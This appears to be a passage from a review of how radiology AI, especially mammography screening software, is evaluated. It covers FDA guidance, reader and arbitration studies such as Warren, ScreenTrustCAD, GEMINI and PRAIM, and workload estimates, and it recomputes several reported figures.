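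Researchers have a practical reason to prefer a wide margin. If two processes are truly equal, halving the margin means cutting the variance to a quarter, and that requires at least four times as many cases with the same readers. The FDA asks manufacturers to state their hypotheses and success criteria in advance, but its guidance sets no margin. Setting the margin in advance stops researchers from choosing it to suit the results, though it may still be too wide.

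### What American regulators ask for

The current version of the FDA's guidance dates from 28 September 2022, and the FDA still listed it as final in July 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but a regulation requires manufacturers of much of this software to show that their product improves readers' performance. The FDA recommends an ROC-type measure as part of the main analysis and confidence intervals that allow for variation in both readers and cases. It also recommends reporting results by relevant subgroups, such as lesion size and scanner type.

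The FDA worries about reused test sets because developers can tune a product to them, even without meaning to. It encourages companies to use new cases whenever the algorithm has changed. A company that does reuse cases should limit how often it does so, keep its developers away from the cases and recruit new readers each time.

Studies usually compare a reader using the software with one reader working without it. For software intended as a second reader, the FDA also accepts a comparison with two clinicians. A product can help one radiologist but add far less than a second radiologist would, so a hospital thinking of replacing the second radiologist with AI should check which comparison the manufacturer made. The FDA's guidance doesn't cover software that only sorts the worklist.

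In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition from the company Harrison.ai to exempt several kinds of radiology software from premarket review under certain conditions. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency said that over several years it had put on hold every application it eventually cleared in one product category, each time partly because of problems with performance testing or results. Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists would readily notice if a product went wrong. The FDA replied that a patient's true condition is often unknown when the reader sees the flag, and that in screening it may take a biopsy to find out.

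The FDA has not settled how to test generative models such as Mosaic's. In August 2026 it suggested a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on doctors' training, in which a product would pass laboratory benchmarks and then a clinical check. The suggestion appeared in a discussion paper and changed no requirements (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

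### When AI reads first

Most multi-reader studies compare a reader with AI to the same reader without it. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, instead tested what a second human reader does with an opinion from AI or from a colleague. They used mammograms from 220 women in Strasbourg, 85 of whom had 95 cancers between them. Biopsy confirmed the cancers, and two years of normal follow-up confirmed that the other women were cancer-free.

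Five radiologists and a commercial program, Breast-SlimView, each acted as first reader and drew boxes around suspicious spots. (The program's maker, Hera-MI, is among the authors' affiliations.) Four other radiologists then read every case once as second readers. For each of them, a random half of the cases showed the AI's boxes and the other half showed a human's. The researchers separately randomized whether to reveal who had drawn the boxes. The second reader could accept, dismiss or add boxes, and that decision was final, with no arbitration.

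The researchers set the AI's operating point to match the average sensitivity of the human first readers. It had much lower specificity at that point:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, first reading | 83.6% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Humans, first reading | 84.3% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| Final decision after AI | 85.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| Final decision after a human | 90.7% | 83.6% | 85.0% |

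The paper's abstract presents the figures in the third row as the AI's own performance, but the body shows that they are the results after a second reader corrected the AI's output.

The final decision was correct in 80.8% of cases when AI read first and 85.0% when a human did. These percentages give an odds ratio of about 0.74 (80.8/19.2 divided by 85.0/15.0), and Sossavi's model gives 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.97). Sossavi calls this the total effect because it combines the quality of the first reading with the second reader's response to it.

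To isolate how second readers responded to the first reading, they adjusted the model for whether that reading was correct, breast density and disclosure. The odds ratio was then 2.14 (1.45 to 3.15) in favour of AI. With these factors held constant, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision if the first reading came from AI.

These two results are compatible because the AI left second readers far more errors to correct. Out of 100 breasts, the AI misjudged 26, and second readers reduced that to about 19. Human first readers misjudged between 15 and 16, and second readers reduced that to 15. Second readers mostly found additional cancers when they followed a human, but mostly removed false alarms when they followed the AI. Sensitivity rose little after the AI, partly because second readers dismissed 13 correct AI marks.

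Sossavi and colleagues suggest that readers were healthily sceptical of AI, but I'd give at least as much weight to the possibility that the AI's mistakes were easier to spot. Second readers rejected 63% of its false marks on large, benign calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses, so comparing marks that are equally correct doesn't ensure that they are equally hard to judge. Also, in half of the cases, nobody had told the second readers whose boxes they were looking at.

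Revealing the first reader's identity raised the correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1% (p = 0.029). The percentages match 60 and 84 corrections in 440 readings each, so they appear to be shares of all readings, not of the first reader's errors. According to the abstract, the rise came from disclosing that the first reader was AI, but the comparison in the body pools AI and human first readers, so it doesn't show that knowing about the AI made the difference. The result is still some reason to consider disclosure when designing how to show a flag.

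### Reweighting the results to screening prevalence

About 21% of the breasts in Sossavi's set had cancer, so the recall rate in that set is of no use to a screening programme. Sossavi and colleagues therefore recalculated their results for a prevalence of 0.6%. They weighted each reading of a breast with cancer by 0.006/0.21, or about 0.03, and each reading of a breast without cancer by 0.994/0.79, or about 1.26.

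The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary screens, of which six show cancer and 994 do not. Multiply the six by the sensitivity to get the cancers recalled, and the 994 by one minus the specificity to get the false alarms:

| Per 1,000 screens | AI first | Human first |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers recalled | 6 × 0.852 = 5.1 | 6 × 0.907 = 5.4 |
| False alarms | 994 × 0.2047 = 203.5 | 994 × 0.164 = 163.0 |
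| All recalls | 208.6 | 168.5 |
| PPV | 2.5% | 3.2% |

The paper reports 208 recalls per 1,000 for the AI-first process and 168 for the human-first process, which match the recomputed values apart from rounding. Its PPVs, 2.7% and 3.0%, differ slightly from the recomputed ones, and rounding can't explain the difference. They would mean that AI-first found 5.6 cancers per 1,000 and human-first 5.0, which contradicts the paper's own sensitivities. The recomputed PPVs are more likely to be right, and they make AI-first look somewhat worse.

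Either way, no screening programme would accept these recall rates. The Dutch programme recalled 36 women per 1,000, and even the human-first process here would recall more than four times as many. The weights apply to single breasts, so the rate per woman would be even higher. Reweighting corrects the mix of cases but keeps the sensitivity and specificity that readers showed in the test, so we can't use it to determine how the same readers would behave in a clinic.

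### What a test set cannot show

Readers in a study know that no patient's care depends on their answers. Some will try harder than usual because researchers are watching, while others will mark more cases for recall because a false alarm harms nobody. In Kwon's study, radiologists took a median of six seconds per case without AI and three seconds with it, including the time to draw a box and enter a score. This halving is weak evidence of how much time AI would save with real patients.

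Readers may also behave differently because disease is so common in the test, an effect the FDA calls context bias. Researchers disagree about what to tell readers. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* treats keeping them unaware of the prevalence as part of good design, while Kwon's team told its readers that about half of the lesions were malignant, to avoid distorting their thresholds. Withholding the prevalence may not help for long, since anyone who reads 500 mammograms will probably notice if half of them show cancer.

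Sossavi and colleagues argue that their comparisons remain valid because every arm had the same excess of cancer. That holds within the study, but the effect they measured may not carry over to a clinic. At the AI's first-reading accuracy, about 44% of the breasts it flagged in the test set had cancer. At 0.6% prevalence, 1.7% would, or one in 57. A radiologist who finds that nearly half of the flags are right has good reason to check each one carefully, but may not do so when almost all are wrong.

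Screening had already detected every cancer in the set, so the study can't show whether AI would find the ones that screening misses.

Finally, a set of 220 cases is too short for readers to develop the habits that might come with long use of the software. Two of Sossavi's four second readers had never used it at work, and all four had 30 minutes of preparation and ten practice cases. After months of mostly false flags, a radiologist might start dismissing them by reflex, and one who has come to trust the software might search less carefully where it marks nothing.

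## Testing AI in place of the second human reader

When AI replaces the second reader, the cases it flags go to arbitration, where people decide whether to recall the patient. They can dismiss correct flags as well as wrong ones, so a study that only compares the software's accuracy with a radiologist's misses the effect of arbitration.

Two papers on the same Google software show how much that step matters. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran it on mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. The software alone had a sensitivity of 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader, and a specificity of 94.3%, against 95.2%. Both sensitivities are low because they include cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. Kelly's team then calculated that, at services that arbitrate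 every recall, replacing one of the two readers with the software would raise the number of cancers flagged by 17.7%, from 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000 women.

That calculation counts cancers sent to arbitration. In a companion study, real readers arbitrated, and the number of cancers recalled rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Real readers as arbitrators

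The companion study is Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*. The team sampled 50,000 women from two London centres, most of them screened in 2016. They excluded 4,354 whose images the software could not handle, for instance because of breast implants or extra views, and 44 with poor records. Of the remaining 45,602 women, 723 were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months. Of these, 352 had screen-detected cancers, 136 had interval cancers and 235 had next-round cancers, which were found at the following screening visit.

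In the human arm, the team used the decisions of the two original readers. In the AI arm, they kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the software's. Each centre's usual rule then determined which cases needed arbitration. Centre 1 arbitrated only disagreements, while centre 2 arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall.

Twenty-two NHS readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two arms. They looked at the current mammogram and any earlier one, then saw the first reader's notes and either the second reader's notes or the boxes the AI had drawn. They knew which cases involved AI, as they would in a clinic. Only one had used AI before.

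Warren's team was right to have new readers arbitrate the human arm as well. The original process had, by definition, recalled all 352 women with screen-detected cancers, but the new arbitrators recalled only 326 of them in the human arm. If the team had compared the AI arm with the original outcomes, ordinary disagreement between arbitrators would have made AI look worse.

After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, a difference of 1.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.7 to 3.2). Specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%, respectively. The AI arm was non-inferior on both measures at the study's margin of five points. That margin is generous, since it would have allowed the AI arm to find 36 fewer cancers than the human arm, a tenth of the human arm's total. But the confidence interval rules out a loss of even one point of sensitivity, so the AI arm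 would also have been non-inferior on sensitivity with a one-point margin.

The specificity gain came almost entirely from centre 1, where the recall rate fell from 4.3% to 3.7%. Among 35 cancers imaged on Siemens machines, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower in the AI arm, although the interval reached zero. This result deserves a larger test because Siemens makes 16% of the machines in the NHS programme, but its images made up less than 1% of the software's training data.

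### Where the early detections went

The averages hide a large loss at arbitration. These counts follow from the percentages that Warren and colleagues report:

| Cancers | Human arm: flagged | Human arm: recalled | AI arm: flagged | AI arm: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen-detected (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Next-round (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
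| All (723) | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

The first reader or the AI flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers, twice as many as two human readers did, but only 8.8% were still flagged after arbitration. Overall, the AI arm had 70 more flagged cancers than the human arm before arbitration and nine more after it.

The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or would soon be diagnosed with it. Of these, 13 had screen-detected cancers, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had next-round cancers. The details only partly support the conclusion that the arbitrators were too stubborn to accept good advice.

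Experts had marked where the cancer was or later appeared in 84 of the 93 women. In 36 of those 84, the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbitrator who dismissed one of those marks was right about the mark, even though the study counts the case as a cancer lost. In another 20 women, the AI marked the cancer but also marked other spots. Four women had more than one cancer, and the AI found only one of them. In the remaining 24, the AI marked the cancer and nothing else.

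Earlier mammograms also played a part. They were available for 75.3% of the 93 women, compared with 50.5% of all AI-arm cases that went to arbitration. Arbitrators may have been reassured when a spot had not changed in three years, and they knew the software does not use earlier images. They reported that the earlier images changed their decision in 65.7% of the overruled cases that had them (the paper's discussion gives 71%). But they reported the same for 60.0% of all AI-arm cases with earlier images, so the earlier images probably explain only some of the dismissals.

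Readers were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of AI-arm arbitrations overall. This adds little, because people who overrule a flag will usually say they disagree with it. The end-of-study survey is more informative. Of the 21 readers who responded, 15 "somewhat trusted" the software, the second-lowest of five options, and 12 complained that it flagged too many calcifications. The software also showed its boxes without scores, so a strong suspicion looked the same as one that barely reached the operating point.

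The arbitrators had good reason to be sceptical. They correctly dismissed 2,307 AI flags on women without cancer, about 25 for every cancer they wrongly dismissed. Accepting all the flags they dismissed would have added far more false alarms for each extra cancer than the human second reader in the Dutch programme, who added six or seven.

Better arbitration could therefore realistically recover closer to the 24 clearly marked cancers than to all 93. That is about 0.5 per 1,000 women screened, still more than half of what the Dutch second reader contributed. Some of those 24 women might have had a normal result even if an arbitrator had recalled them, because further imaging does not always confirm a very early cancer.

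### ScreenTrustCAD

Decisions in ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital in 2021 and 2022, affected patients, whereas Warren's arbitrators knew that theirs would not. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports the trial, in which two radiologists and a program from Lunit each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing the others' results. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists who could see the AI's score and markings discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman.

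Because every woman had all three readings, the team could work out what each combination of readers would have found:

| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI | AI alone | Two radiologists and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases sent to discussion | 4,104 | 4,972 | 3,162 | 6,002 |
| Women recalled | 1,629 | 1,556 | 861 | 1,716 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |

The AI flagged 19 cancers that neither radiologist had flagged. Removing the second radiologist lost eight cancers that only that person had flagged, for a net gain of 11, or 4% (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%). This result was well clear of the trial's margin, a 15% relative loss, which would have allowed the new process to miss 37 more cancers.

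With AI as second reader, 21% more cases went to discussion but 4% fewer women were recalled, because the radiologists discussing the cases rejected nearly all of those that only the AI had flagged. A later analysis by the same team, covered in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, found that radiologists recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by AI and 14.2% of those flagged by a single radiologist. Among the women they recalled, 22% of the AI-only group had cancer, compared with 3.4% of the single-radiologist group.

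These figures suggest that the radiologists wanted stronger evidence before acting on an AI flag than on a colleague's, and that they would have found more cancers by applying a more even standard. The figures don't prove either point, because nobody yet knows how many of the women whose flags were dismissed had cancer. The team also points out that cases flagged only by AI may have shown fainter signs.

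The trial's design makes its results harder to apply elsewhere because, when only the AI had flagged a case, the radiologists discussing it knew that two colleagues had passed it. In a hospital that had replaced its second reader with AI, only one radiologist would have passed it. Dembrower and colleagues think this made the radiologists less likely to recall these patients, and that the results therefore understate how many cancers AI could find. By the same reasoning, the results would also understate the false alarms, so a hospital that made the switch might not see a 4% drop in recalls. Warren's study avoids this problem because its arbitrators saw only one human opinion beside the AI's, but they still dismissed most of the early cancers.

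ScreenTrustCAD followed up only the women it recalled, so it has no count of interval cancers yet. The hospital has nonetheless replaced one of its two readers with the program, according to a Lunit announcement in Imaging Technology News (2024).

### Simulated arbitration

Trials like these are slow and expensive, so many researchers have run AI on old mammograms and simulated the rest of the process. Their results depend heavily on what they assume about arbitration.

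The Dutch simulation left it out. Van Winkel, Peters and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an independent second reader*, applied a commercial program to 42,236 mammograms and followed the women for four years. One human reader plus AI flagged 349 of the 580 cancers that had appeared by then, and sensitivity was 8.4 percentage points higher than with two human readers. But recalls rose from 1,244 to 2,112, or from 2.9% to 5.0% of screens, which meant about 17 extra false alarms for each extra cancer flagged.

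In Warren's study, the AI arm was 9.7 points ahead of the human arm before arbitration and 1.2 points ahead after it. The Dutch gain is comparable to the lead before arbitration, and if Dutch arbitrators behaved like London ones, most of that gain would disappear along with the false alarms. Van Winkel and colleagues say the process would need effective arbitration. Radboudumc, the hospital that led the study, published an announcement titled *AI also assesses Dutch mammograms better than radiologists*, which describes the extra detections and a possible saving of several million euros a year but doesn't mention this need.

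*AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2024) did include arbitration in its simulation of 249,402 Danish screens. Where the AI disagreed with the human reader and no real arbitration existed, the study simulated a decision with the same accuracy as the original arbitrators. This assumes that people judge an AI's flags as well as they judge a colleague's, which the London and Stockholm results give reason to doubt.

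In the Danish simulation, replacing the second reader with AI lowered sensitivity by 1.58 percentage points, or about 30 of the 2,033 cancers, while replacing the first reader did not change it significantly. The second readers in this programme were more experienced and more accurate than the first readers, so sensitivity fell more when AI replaced them. The performance of "one reader plus AI" therefore depends on which reader remains, and a programme should decide this before it starts. A programme that assigns readers at random or by availability would expect a result between these two.

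A small Japanese reader study, *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for screening mammography* (Nakai and colleagues, 2024), did use real people and had a more favourable result. Replacing the second reader with AI raised sensitivity by 7.6 percentage points and lowered specificity by 3.4. But 90 of the study's 278 women had cancer, whereas 93% of the arbitrated cases in Warren's study were negative, so Warren's result is the better guide to screening.

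### How much work it saves

In Warren's study, replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of ordinary readings but raised the number of arbitrations by 53% overall (22% at centre 2 and 142% at centre 1). Centre 1 started from a much lower number of arbitrations because cases that both readers wanted to recall skipped arbitration there.

Warren and colleagues assume that one arbitration takes as much time as five ordinary reads. The sum for both centres is then:

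| | Two human readers | One reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reads | 91,204 | 45,602 |
| Arbitrations | 3,449 | 5,283 |
| Arbitrations, as reads (× 5) | 17,245 | 26,415 |
| Total, in reads | 108,449 | 72,017 |

The total falls by 33.6%, but the paper reports a saving of 40% and gives no formula in its methods section. The authors probably subtracted the extra arbitrations from the reads saved, then divided by the ordinary reads alone: (45,602 − 9,170) / 91,204 = 40%. The same calculation reproduces the paper's figures for each centre, 36% and 44%. It leaves the human arm's existing arbitration time out of the baseline, which makes the saving look larger. With that time included, the two centres save 33% and 34%, so most of the difference between them disappears.

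Neither version includes the women whose mammograms the software could not process, who would still need two human readers. Adding their reads to both sides of the comparison reduces the saving to 31%. Kelly and colleagues counted both the existing arbitrations and the unprocessed cases across five services and found a saving of 32%.

The estimate of five reads per arbitration comes from a 2005 British study, in which an arbitration took 132 seconds and a single read took 25. If arbitration takes longer than five reads, the saving shrinks quickly. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) uses deliberately generous estimates of one minute for a read and 12.5 minutes of radiologists' time for a consensus case. At that ratio, the saving in Warren's study would be 17%. Some British services let radiographers do ordinary reads but not arbitration,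 so AI could free radiographers' time but give radiologists more work.

Hovda's team examined how much of breast radiologists' work consists of reading screening mammograms. Across Norway's 16 breast centres in 2024, it took up 6.5 person-years out of 70.7 posts, or 9%. Radiologists spend the rest of their time on consensus meetings, on examining recalled women and on patients with symptoms. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save about 3.3 person-years nationwide, or 4.5% of the total.

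Even that saving assumes that nothing else changes. Norway sends every case that either reader flags to consensus, as centre 2 does. If its consensus meetings grew by the same 22%, the extra work would cancel about 0.6 of the 3.3 person-years saved. Recalls matter more, because each takes about an hour of a radiologist's time. Hovda and colleagues calculate that a rise in the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5% would add 4.6 person-years of work, more than the AI had saved. The recall rate rose by nearly that much in the Dutch simulation. A programme that wants to save radiologists' time therefore depends on its arbitrators to reject most of the AI's extra flags, and some of the rejected flags will mark early cancers.

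Britain is about to test these trade-offs in the EDITH trial, which will involve 700,000 women at 30 sites, according to *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the start of recruitment in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, but warned that the technology would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

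## Reviewing AI flags after the human decision

A programme can also keep its two human readers and have AI check the cases they pass as normal. The check's value depends on how many flags reviewers must read for each real finding, and on how well they tell real findings from false flags.

### The procedure

The steps are much the same in breast screening and in a general hospital:

1. The readers commit to a decision before they see any AI result.
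2. Software compares that decision with the AI output. Screening decisions are yes or no, so this is easy. Hospital radiologists write reports in free text, so a language program must first work out which findings a report mentions.
3. If the readers passed a case that the AI flagged, the system sends it to a named reviewer with the suspicious region marked.
4. The reviewer accepts or rejects the flag and records the reason.
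5. If the reviewer accepts it, staff recall the patient, or correct the report and tell the treating doctor.

The review should finish before the patient gets a result. In two pilots at a Hungarian breast screening service, women heard the readers' decision before any extra recall (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023, *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*). When the check became routine, the service waited for the review before informing women. Waiting spares them a reversal and may make reviewers less reluctant to recall them.

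Reviewers should record why they reject flags as well as why they accept them, because the reasons for rejection show which errors the software keeps making. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, the external radiologist wrote an assessment only when accepting a flag, so 5,242 rejections had no recorded explanation.

### GEMINI

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such a check. In the study, called GEMINI, the software Mia ran alongside routine double reading of 10,889 women's mammograms in Aberdeen in 2023. Technical problems and the software's exclusions kept out about 6,000 other women. Some of the authors work for Mia's maker, but the Aberdeen team analysed the results in a workspace the company could not access.

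Double reading found 106 cancers. Mia flagged 1,345 women whom the readers had not recalled, or 12% of the women in the study. Panels of two or three senior readers reviewed these mammograms and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. That is about 122 flags and five recalls for each extra cancer. The PPV of these recalls was 20%, close to the centre's usual 21.9%, so the panels removed most of the false flags without lowering the standard for recall.

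Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive and none was low grade, so overdiagnosis is less of a worry than it was with the extra cancers found by the second reader in England, although 11 is a very small number. Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration, where the arbitrator dismissed a reader's suspicion, so the AI flag reopened an earlier decision.

A member of the team timed the reviews with a stopwatch. The published times are in bands, so the hours below assume that each review took the midpoint of its band:

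| Review time | Flags | Hours, at the midpoint | Women recalled | Cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 seconds | 848 | 3.5 | 7 | 3 |
| 30–60 seconds | 357 | 4.5 | 19 | 4 |
| 1–2 minutes | 114 | 2.9 | 19 | 2 |
| 2–5 minutes | 16 | 0.9 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | – | 5 | 0 |

The total is 11.8 hours, or about one hour of panel time per cancer. The true figure could be from 30 to 100 minutes, depending on where the reviews fell within each band. With two or three people on the panel, the midpoint estimate is two to three hours of readers' time per cancer.

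The panel's review takes little time compared with ordinary second reading, in which the Dutch second readers needed 11 to 16 hours for each cancer they added. It also takes less time than the recalls that follow. Each extra cancer required five recalls, and a recall takes about an hour of a radiologist's time by Hovda's Norwegian estimate.

The panels dismissed 1,290 flags. In 54% of these cases, the breast had not changed noticeably since the previous mammogram. Another 30% of the marked regions looked benign, and 7% contained calcium in blood vessels. The remaining reasons included surgical scars, spots that earlier tests had cleared and marks where the panel saw no lesion. A program that compared each mammogram with the previous one might remove up to about 690 flags, half the total, but it would probably also remove flags on some slow-growing cancers.

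The three-year follow-up is not finished, so it is still unknown how many of the 1,290 women had cancer. Warren and colleagues found that arbitrators in London overruled some correct AI flags, and the Aberdeen panels may well have done the same.

### Seventeen ways to use the same scores

Mia scored every mammogram in the background, so de Vries and colleagues could also simulate other arrangements. They specified 17 workflows in advance, built from three components:

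- **Additional read.** People review AI flags after double reading, as above. The team ran this live at one operating point and simulated it at a stricter one.
- **Triage negatives.** If the first reader and the AI both call a mammogram normal, no second person reads it. The team simulated three operating points.
- **Triage.** The AI also stands in for the second reader when it agrees with the first reader that the woman needs a recall. The team simulated two operating points.

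These make seven workflows, and ten combinations of an additional read with one of the triage rules make up the rest. The operating points run from OP1, which raises the fewest flags, to OP4, which raises the most. The main results, compared with ordinary double reading, were:

| Workflow | Cancers found | Women recalled | Human reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional read, OP2 (live) | +11 | +11.3% | +6% |
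| Additional read, OP1 | +10 | +9.3% | +4% |
| Triage negatives, OP3 | no change | −12.2% | −37% |
| Triage, OP1 | −1 | −5.8% | −44% |
| Triage negatives, OP3, with additional read, OP2 | +11 | −0.8% | −31% |

The last row shows the team's main workflow. Its recall rate barely changes because the additional read recalls 55 more women, while the triage rule offsets this by stopping second readers from raising false alarms about women whom both the first reader and the AI class as normal.

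The workload figures are based on one person reviewing each flag, but the live study used two or three. The main workflow saves 25% of reads with two reviewers and 19% with three. With two or three reviewers counted, the live additional read increased the number of reads by 12% to 18%, not 6%.

The triage results also assume that first readers would work the same way if they knew there would often be no second reader. "No change" in cancers found means only that the workflow still found every cancer that double reading had found. Interval cancers will show what every workflow missed.

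### PRAIM's safety net

The PRAIM study in Germany tested a quicker kind of check, in which the alert goes straight back to the reader. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the study, which covered 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and each could choose for each case between an ordinary viewer and one with AI support from the company Vara.

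The AI viewer tagged the least suspicious 57% of examinations as normal in the worklist. It also had a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these normal, an alert appeared with the suspicious region marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the alert. If they accepted it, the case went to the usual consensus conference, which decided whether to recall the patient.

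At least one radiologist used the AI viewer for 260,739 women. In this group, the safety net worked as follows:

| Stage | Examinations |
|---|---|
| Score high enough to trigger the safety net | 3,959 |
| Alert shown, because the reader had judged the case normal | 2,233 |
| Alert accepted | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

That is 11 alerts per cancer, against 122 flags per cancer in GEMINI. PRAIM's threshold was much higher, so the difference doesn't mean that Vara was 11 times better. Mia suggested recall for 14.6% of women, about ten times the share that triggered Vara's safety net, and a program that flags only the most suspicious cases will be right more often.

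The checks also came at different stages. GEMINI flagged women whom the whole process had cleared, while a PRAIM alert appeared after a single reader's judgement, so the other reader might have caught the cancer anyway. Eisemann and colleagues' claim that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed is therefore probably too strong. In Coolen's Dutch data, the second reader caught about a third of the cancers that the first reader had missed.

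Comparing the two groups of women gives a better estimate of the total gain. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance. The 204 safety-net cancers amount to 0.8 per 1,000. The confidence interval for the overall gain is 0.3 to 1.7 per 1,000, so we can't tell from it how many of those cancers would have been missed without AI.

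The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists could see the normal tag before choosing a viewer. Some read the tagged cases with AI and then switched to their usual software for the rest, so the AI group had a disproportionate number of women unlikely to have cancer. The team discovered this during the study and changed its analysis, giving most weight to the readers and kinds of case for which the two viewers were about equally likely to be used. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and the AI group had the higher unadjusted recall rate, at 44.5 against 38.4. Several checks supported the adjusted results, but a randomised trial would not have needed those checks.

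After adjustment, ductal carcinoma in situ accounted for 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000. Invasive cancer increased by 7.8%, with an interval that included zero. Only follow-up can show how many of these lesions were overdiagnosed, and it should also show how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated that if nobody had read the normal-tagged mammograms, readings would have fallen by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, while cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women with a normal tag and found 20 cancers among them, or one in 95 recalls, so leaving these mammograms unread would have missed few of the cancers they found. But the radiologists could see the tag while reading and may have missed other cancers because of it.

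In September 2026 Vara announced European certification for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM tested AI-supported double reading, not autonomous reading. The calculation above is therefore the closest PRAIM comes to testing the autonomous use.

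### Checks after the report is signed

Outside screening, a single radiologist usually signs the report, so a later AI check may be the only second look a scan gets. The number of flags per confirmed finding varies enormously between studies:

| Check | Flags reviewed | Confirmed findings | Flags per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 5,289 | 35 | 151 |
| Mammograms, GEMINI | 1,345 | 11 | 122 |
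| Mammograms, Hungary (routine use) | 1,186 | 11 | 108 |
| Liver lesions on chest CT | 136 | 13 | 10 |
| Emergency CT | 46 | 26 | 1.8 |

The chest X-ray check took little work, although it looks like the worst of these by flags per confirmed finding. The external radiologist rejected most flags at a glance and finished all 5,289 in under five hours, which is less than nine minutes per confirmed finding. Flags per finding is therefore a poor measure of workload without the time per flag.

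That radiologist passed 47 cases back to the two hospitals, whose radiologists confirmed 35, or 0.1% of the 25,104 X-rays. These were 25 lung nodules, six small pneumothoraces (air leaks around the lung) and four areas of consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung. The hospital radiologists rejected the other 12 because the finding was doubtful, irrelevant or already known from earlier images, which the external reviewer could not see. The general phrases that caused some of the false flags appeared in 18% of a sample of 529 flagged reports.

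The liver study had far fewer flags to review because it looked for one kind of lesion. Sarah Thomas's team at Duke University ran AI on 2,573 chest CT scans ordered to look for blood clots. These scans also show part of the liver, where a radiologist concentrating on the lungs can easily overlook a lesion. The software flagged 136 scans for a possible lesion that the radiologist's report did not mention, and reviewers confirmed 13. The team estimated that reviewers without AI would need to check at least 66 scans to find one missed lesion, according to Ridley in *AI speeds up peer review by flagging potential missed reads*.

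The emergency CT check kept its ratio low partly by excluding most disagreements. *Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes a health system that used AI to look for bleeding in the brain, broken necks and clots in the lungs on 111,674 scans. The software alerted a quality team only if the report was negative, the AI gave a high probability of disease and the radiologist had never opened the AI result. 46 scans met all three conditions, and 26 contained a missed diagnosis. In 85% of these cases, staff corrected the report and documented that they had passed on the result within 24 hours.

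The third condition makes sense if the aim is to catch oversights, since a radiologist who opened the AI result and disagreed has already considered it. But it also excludes cases where the radiologist looked at a correct flag and wrongly dismissed it. A hospital could catch some of these errors by reviewing a sample of the cases where the radiologist opened the result and disagreed.

In autumn 2025, a trial in Shenyang, China, used the full procedure on 10,333 patients who had liver CT scans. According to Biotech Hunter's *Interventional AI-Human Collaboration for Liver Tumor Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, radiologists wrote and checked their reports as usual while the software analysed the day's scans. The next day, a dedicated senior radiologist judged disagreements between the software and the reports, and passed difficult ones to a panel. The check found 51 overlooked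 lesions, 15 of them malignant, and led to 37 amended reports, according to Yesil's *AI safety net catches missed liver tumors* (2026).

Yesil notes that the trial had no comparison group. This has little effect on the count of misses, because the radiologists had finished their reports before the AI result arrived. But it makes the benefit to patients harder to judge, since some of the 15 cancers might have been found soon afterwards without the check.

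### Choosing an operating point

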